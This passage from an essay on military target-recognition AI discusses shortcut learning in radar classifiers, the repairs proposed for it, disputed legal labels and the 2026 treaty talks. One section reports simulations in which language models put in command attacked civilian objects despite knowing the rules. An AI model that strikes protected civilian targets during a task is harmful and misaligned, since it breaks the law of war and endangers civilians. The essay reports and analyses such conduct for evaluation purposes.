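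A test might have 100 cases, 80 on which all competent people agree and 20 on which they split 60 to 40, with the majority's answer used as the label. One system gets only eight cases wrong, all of them agreed ones, for example by marking surrendering soldiers as targets. Another gets every agreed case right but sides with the minority in eight of the disputed ones. Both score 92 per cent, although the first makes errors that everyone would condemn and the second may have made no errors at all.

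The gap can be much larger when disputed cases are common. In the earlier example of 100 tankers, the ICRC's reading and the American one differ on the 50 carrying oil for an armed group to sell. A system that identified every cargo correctly and applied the ICRC's reading without error would score 50 per cent on a test labelled according to the American reading. Retraining it on American labels could raise its score to 100 per cent without teaching it anything new about the lorries.

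If the dispute has a right answer, accuracy would have a clear meaning, but a test could not show which side was right, because whoever wrote the labels would first have had to decide. Engineers can still measure whether a system identified the cargo and destination correctly, and whether it applied a stated reading of the law consistently. Even an opponent of the American reading could check the claim "ninety-eight per cent accurate on the American reading", because it states which reading the labels followed, whereas "ninety-eight per cent accurate at recognising legitimate targets" does not.

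## What each proposed repair fixes

Researchers have proposed a repair for almost every failure of target recognition, but each one usually leaves the other failures in place. A network that attends only to the lorry in an image still can't detect what is under the tarpaulin. Giving a system the information that a tanker is carrying oil for sale doesn't settle whether the tanker is a legitimate target.

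### Tests that expose the shortcut

The easiest measure only detects the problem. Shaya recommends publishing the following beside any accuracy figure for a radar recogniser: how well a network does on the background alone, how well it does on the vehicle alone, and how far the test angle is from the nearest training angle. On ATRNet-STAR, the network given only backgrounds scored 75.6 per cent on fresh images from its training scenes and 6.9 per cent in new scenes. Those two scores would show a buyer that much of what a network learns from the images applies only to the places where they were taken.

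Blacking out everything except a square around the vehicle is also a repair of sorts. It achieved 30.8 per cent accuracy in new scenes, close to the 33.6 per cent achieved by the best published network design for ordinary radar images on that test, though both were wrong roughly two-thirds of the time.

A mask has to fit the vehicle, but an army may not know how big an enemy's vehicle is. Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, make this objection to methods that assume every target has the same known size. Cutting along the vehicle's outline removes more of the ground but is harder. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*, point out that users are unlikely to have a precise outline before they have identified the vehicle.

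### Training a network to ignore the ground

Peng and colleagues need outlines only for the training images. They start with a network that somebody has trained in the usual way. For each training image x they make a copy, x̃, with the same vehicle and shadow but different ground, which is random noise in 80 per cent of the copies and blank in the rest. The network then trains on both versions with the loss

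L = ½[ℓ(f(x), y) + ℓ(f(x̃), y)] + λD(h(x), h(x̃))

The first part penalises the network for misnaming either version. In the second part, h is the features the network computes in a late internal layer, and D measures how much they differ between the two versions. D gives most weight to the features that change most when the ground changes, and λ sets how much the second part counts. The method is called contrastive feature alignment.

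The repair was tested on six networks with MSTAR images. The hardest test replaced the ground in the images with real clutter that the same radar had recorded elsewhere.

| | Ordinary training | With alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the standard test | 96–98% | 96–98% |
| Clutter's contribution to the score (Shapley value) | 24–44% | 5–9% |
| Accuracy lost when real clutter replaced the ground | 48–73 points | 0–5 points |
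| Accuracy lost when the ground became brighter | 35–73 points | 2–22 points |

Five of the six networks did very slightly worse on the standard test after the repair, so a buyer who looked only at that test would have kept the fragile versions. Removing the second part of the loss, while still training on the altered copies, made results on real clutter more than four points worse. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from varying the ground, the simpler half of the method.

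On the brighter ground, networks designed for everyday photographs still lost 17.5 to 21.5 points, while the three designed for radar lost less than five. The swapped clutter was also an easier test than a new place, because pasting a vehicle onto different ground leaves the vehicle's echoes and shadow unchanged. A network that ignored the ground completely might still fail on most vehicles in a new place, as Shaya's did when the surroundings were hidden.

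Dong and colleagues tackle the same problem with causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from correlations. They first trained two networks on MSTAR chips cropped to four sizes and found that accuracy fell as they left in more ground. But Shaya's network did slightly better on whole chips than on the vehicle alone, so extra ground evidently doesn't harm every network on MSTAR.

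Their method splits the network's internal features into n slices, F₁ to Fₙ, and calculates

P(Y | do(X_f)) = Σᵢ P(Y | X_f, Fᵢ) P(Fᵢ)

Here Y is the label and X_f is the part of the features that comes from the vehicle. The "do" means that the formula describes what the label would be if somebody set those features directly, which would break their link with the background. In practice every slice counts equally, and a second module gives each feature a weight. The weight should be large for vehicle features and small for ground features, and an extra term in the training loss enforces this.

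Dong and colleagues report that the term improves existing networks on MSTAR. A better score on the standard MSTAR test is weak evidence that a network has stopped using the background, because using the background raises the score on that test. Swapping the clutter, as Peng did, checks this more directly. The researchers also built the causal diagram on their own assumption that the vehicle matters and the ground doesn't. That assumption is right for recognising a T-72, but a classifier of legitimate targets based on the same diagram would be trained to ignore the gun battery next to a lorry.

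*IRASNet*, a network design from 2024, is meant for recognisers trained on simulated images. It suppresses clutter in its internal features, learns from outlines where the vehicle and shadow are, and is trained to remove signs of which image set a picture came from. Like Peng's method, it needs somebody to mark the vehicle in the training images.

### Training for the worst-off group

Another approach doesn't need outlines, but it does need the images sorted into groups. In the earlier example of a collection with nearly all its tanks on gravel and nearly all its lorries on grass, there are four groups: tanks on gravel, tanks on grass, lorries on gravel and lorries on grass. The worst-group loss is

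G(θ) = max_g (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ), summing over the images i in group g

where n_g is the number of images in group g. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over all images, so it can neglect a small group. Training on G works on whichever group has the highest average loss at the time.

The classifier that followed the background scored 95 per cent overall but got every tank on grass wrong. The classifier that used only shape scored 85 per cent overall. If its errors are spread evenly, it also scores 85 per cent on its worst group, compared with 0 per cent for the background classifier.

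A large network can satisfy this objective by memorising its training images. If the collection has only 25 tanks on grass, the network can learn those 25 images individually, bring the loss close to zero in every group, and still rely on the background to classify new images. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues reported this problem in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020). Their method worked well only when they also restricted the network's adjustable values more tightly than usual or stopped training early.

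Somebody also has to think of the groups. An engineer who suspects that the network relies on the ground can sort the pictures by ground, but nobody photographing insects would have thought to sort the pictures by the bubbles in the alcohol. Some methods look for the groups automatically, for example by training one network and then training a second with extra weight on the images the first got wrong. Those images will include tanks on grass, but also any lorries mislabelled as tanks, so the second network gives extra weight to labelling mistakes too.

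No weighting can help a group that has no images. If MSTAR has no images of a T-72 on the patch of grass where the lorry stood, somebody has to collect or simulate them.

Images from several sites make it possible to look for features that stay reliable from site to site. Suppose the background agrees with the label 95 per cent of the time at one site and 60 per cent at another, while shape agrees 85 per cent of the time at both. Invariant risk minimisation, a method from 2019, favours features for which the same classifier is best at every site, so it should keep shape and drop the background. It can't do this if the background is equally informative at both sites. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared many such methods in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) and found that none clearly beat ordinary training when they tuned everything with equal care.

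A proxy can also pass this test. If lorries near army depots carry army supplies about equally often in ten districts, nearness to a depot is a stable feature, and the method will keep it.

### Classifiers that disagree on purpose

An engineer who can't name the spurious feature may still be able to find it by comparing classifiers. In *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), Lee, Yao and Finn train several classifiers at once to fit the labelled images. The loss also rewards them for disagreeing on unlabelled images from the place where the system is meant to be used. A person then looks at some of the images they disagree on and chooses the classifier that got them right.

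In the tank example, one classifier might rely on shape and another on the background. In the new region, the shape classifier is right 85 per cent of the time and the background classifier 20 per cent. If their errors are independent, they differ on 71 per cent of the images, and the shape classifier is right on 96 per cent of those. A person who labelled five of those images would pick the better classifier more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Labelling five images takes far less work than labelling a new collection.

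Shape and background have to vary separately in the unlabelled pictures. If every tank in the new region also stands on gravel, the classifiers are unlikely to split over shape and background, and may differ about something trivial instead. A handful of classifiers also covers only a few of the many rules that fit the labels.

When two classifiers disagree about whether something is a legitimate target, a human reviewer has to settle it, and this can be just as difficult. A reviewer who sees only a covered lorry doesn't know which classifier is right either. If the image is of a tanker, with its cargo and buyer written underneath, the reviewer can answer, but the answer will depend on which reading of the law they accept. The method does at least bring the disputed cases to somebody's attention, whereas ordinary training would have chosen between the two classifiers' rules without anyone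 noticing.

### When the picture lacks the answer

Changing the loss function can't reveal a lorry's cargo if the photograph doesn't show it, so the obvious repair is to add other sources, such as a record of where each lorry started. The new source has to be independent of the old one. If a second database copied its entry for a building from the first, their agreement is not further evidence that the entry is correct.

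Putting dates on labels would help with buildings whose use has changed. In the invented list of 1,000 military sites, 2 per cent turned civilian each year, and 132 entries were wrong after seven years. If staff rechecked each site once a year, spreading the work evenly at around 19 checks a week, the average entry would be half a year old and about ten would be wrong at any time.

The date on a label has to be that of the evidence, not of the last review. Staff reviewed the outdated entry for the school in Minab several times, so a "last reviewed" date might have made it look more trustworthy. The date of the newest picture anyone had compared with the label would have been more useful, provided somebody had the time and authority to act on it.

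A classifier can also leave some images unclassified. The simplest rule is to report a class only if its probability reaches some threshold, and otherwise to report "unknown" or send the image to a person. In the earlier mix of pictures, half of which showed covered lorries, labelling every picture gave an error rate of at least 16.6 per cent. With a threshold of 0.9, the classifier labels none of the covered lorries, because only 70 per cent of them are military, and it mislabels only 3.2 per cent of the other pictures.

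That leaves 500 of every 1,000 pictures for reviewers, or ten hours' work at 72 seconds each. If the reviewers have only the same pictures, they will get at least 150 of the 500 wrong, bringing the combined number of errors back to at least 166. Deferral therefore helps only if it sends the case to someone who can find out more, such as an officer with an available drone.

The rule also relies on probabilities that mean what they say, and networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar images. Engineers can instead measure how far an image lies from the training data. If h(x) is the list of numbers in the network's last internal layer, μₖ is its average over the training images of class k, and Σ describes how those numbers normally vary together, a common measure is

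d(x) = minₖ (h(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μₖ)

If a single number averages 10 for tank images and typically varies by 2, an image that gives 18 is four typical deviations from the average, so its squared distance is 16. Engineers might set the cut-off so that the system defers on the most distant 5 per cent of familiar images and on any image farther away.

Checking for images unlike the training data can catch a school bus if the tank recogniser was never trained on one and the bus produces unusual numbers. It may miss images that the network has learned to treat as ordinary, such as the cloudy ones that barely changed the internal description in some of Lehmann's networks. It also doesn't help distinguish a covered lorry full of flour from one full of shells, because the first is no further from the training data than the second.

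### Language models that know the rules

A language model can use information that isn't in the image. An army could give it the recogniser's output, a lorry's route, a report on the lorry's cargo and the text of the rules, and ask whether an attack would be lawful. If the army's lawyers changed their reading of the law, they could rewrite a paragraph instead of relabelling the training images. The model's output could also identify missing information, such as the lorry's destination, which a classifier with two outputs can't do.

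In tests, the better models answer questions about the rules fairly accurately. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested models on military doctrine, and the strongest, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, answered more than 93 per cent of questions correctly in most categories. Weaker models mostly scored between 69 and 84 per cent. Even the strongest did worse on the treatment of detainees and on moral reasoning, where the rules refer to intent and duty.

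*WARBENCH* (2026) scored models on whether their decisions in 136 scenarios complied with the law of war. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 92 per cent, and Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on modest hardware, scored 31. That gap matters for weapons that have to work without a radio link, because they can carry only small models. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of violations and attacks on protected sites another 27. How often a model refused military requests did not predict how lawfully it acted when it did engage, so an army can't take frequent refusals as a sign that a model will follow the law.

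A model can also know a rule and still break it during a campaign. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) put GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 in command during 90 simulated crises in three regions. All three attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. GPT-4o did so even though it was among the best performers on the doctrine questions in *ARMOR 2025*. The simulation used off-the-shelf models, so an army that added its own training and checks might get better results.

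All these models are now old by the standards of the field, and the spread between weak and strong ones suggests that newer ones will score higher. The more lasting problem is that somebody has to supply the facts. The writer of a test scenario can state that a building is a school, but at Minab the official record misidentified the school, and a model that relied on that record could have applied the law perfectly and still approved the strike. Models that accept pictures as well as text could in principle check the record against an image. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) was an early test of that ability. The three strongest models scored only about 55 to 65 on one set of images, though their successors are much more capable.

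### Labels for a disputed category

When people dispute the category itself, the first repair is to change the question labellers are asked. Balagopalan and colleagues found that people report more violations when they only describe features than when they judge whether a rule was broken. An army that wants judgements about whether targets are legitimate should therefore ask for them directly, from people who have read the rule it means to apply. This removes a distortion but does not reduce honest disagreement about the rule.

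Engineers can keep that disagreement in the data instead of taking a majority vote. If a share q of the labellers call an image a legitimate target and the network gives it a score of p, the average loss over their labels is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p = q. If 12 of 20 lawyers say yes, the network does best by answering 0.6. After a majority vote it would do best by answering as close to 1 as possible, and the eight dissenters would leave no trace.

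A label of 0.6 can now mean either that a lorry has a 60 per cent chance of carrying shells, or that 60 per cent of the lawyers would approve an attack on a tanker whose cargo everybody knows. Watching the lorry with a drone for an hour may settle what it is carrying, but watching the tanker can't settle the lawyers' disagreement. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) offers a partial answer for disputed labels, using a model that predicts how each labeller would respond. The user must still choose whose views to count, but the choice is visible.

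It is cleaner to train the recogniser only on facts, such as cargo and destination, and to apply the legal rule in a separate step, using a text that a named authority has written, dated and signed. In the earlier example of 100 tankers, switching from the ICRC's reading to the American one would change the verdict on the 50 that carry oil for sale, without retraining the recogniser. Two allies with different readings could share the facts and each apply its own rule.

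The authority's reading of the rule binds the army that appointed it, but it can still be wrong, and a court or another state may reject it. People then at least know who decided and can challenge that person's reasons, which they can't do when the decision is spread across thousands of labels. Some facts in the rule will also be hard to record as database fields. "Cargo: oil" is easy to enter, but deciding whether something makes an "effective contribution to military action" still takes judgement.

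### Keeping the judgement away from the weapon

The other option is to avoid using a machine for this judgement. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) proposes a treaty that would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, and would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention.

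Such a weapon strikes whatever matches its target profile, so the commander has to judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful. The commander can do this only for targets whose status is unlikely to change before the weapon hits them. Suppose that each hour 2 per cent of the lorries carrying soldiers go back to civilian work. After 12 hours, about a fifth of the lorries that were lawful targets at launch would no longer be. A tank's status can change too, but much more rarely. Military vehicles also look more distinctive, and the ICRC warns that a weapon targeting utility trucks taken over by soldiers could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

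Limiting the system to targets such as enemy tanks would remove most of the missing information and much of the legal dispute, because an enemy tank is clearly a military object. It would not stop the network from learning the wrong features. A network that recognises tanks by the gravel under them could still mistake a bus on gravel for a tank.

People who want stricter rules can object that even a tank isn't always a lawful target. Its crew may be climbing out to surrender, it may be a monument, or it may stand beside a crowded market. The ICRC accepts that limiting the type of target isn't enough, and also asks for limits on area and duration, use only where there are no civilians, and a person who can intervene. The paper leaves out software that only advises people, so its proposal would not cover Maven, or Lavender as the Israeli army describes it.

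Opponents of the limit object that it forbids attacks the law allows. An enemy could move its soldiers and shells in ordinary lorries and be safe from every autonomous weapon. A port could not leave its defence to an automatic gun if attackers came in converted fishing boats, even with only a minute to react. If machines one day identified such targets better than tired gunners do, the limit might also lead to more civilian deaths. The ICRC replies in effect that present practice already follows the limit, since armies mostly use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships. But the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons includes mines, and a mine triggered by weight can go off under a loaded bus as well as under a tank.

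The category's boundaries are also unclear. The tanks among MSTAR's ten vehicles are military by nature on anyone's view, but the list also includes a lorry and a bulldozer. The limit was supposed to avoid questions such as whether an army lorry counts because of how it was built or only because of what it is carrying.

The United States regulates its own weapons without such a limit. The January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test autonomous weapons in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapons must keep to the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. If the software changes, including through machine learning, developers must retest it. Most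 weapons that select their own targets need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

If done seriously, those tests should expose a network that relies on grass or fails in snow, because the directive tells developers to include a new place and an enemy with decoys. But they can't expose a wrong definition of a legitimate target, so a weapon that attacks oil tankers passes if the testers accept the American reading of the law.

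International rules have made little progress. A UN group of government experts had been drafting elements of a possible agreement since 2024. Its working text of December 2025 still contained the limit to objects that are military by nature, but the draft report of July 2026 left it out. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), published in August, the ICRC asked for the limit to be put back, along with a ban on weapons that people trigger by their presence. It still called the draft a strong enough basis for negotiations.

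Those negotiations did not begin. States met in Geneva for the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified and whose members decide by consensus. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting work on binding rules. On 21 November the conference agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

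Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording was cut on the last night. At about two in the morning, the text still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by half past three. Løvold, who writes for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, blames the United States as well as Russia. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty. The agreement does not settle whether the eventual instrument will be binding, and any single member can still block it.
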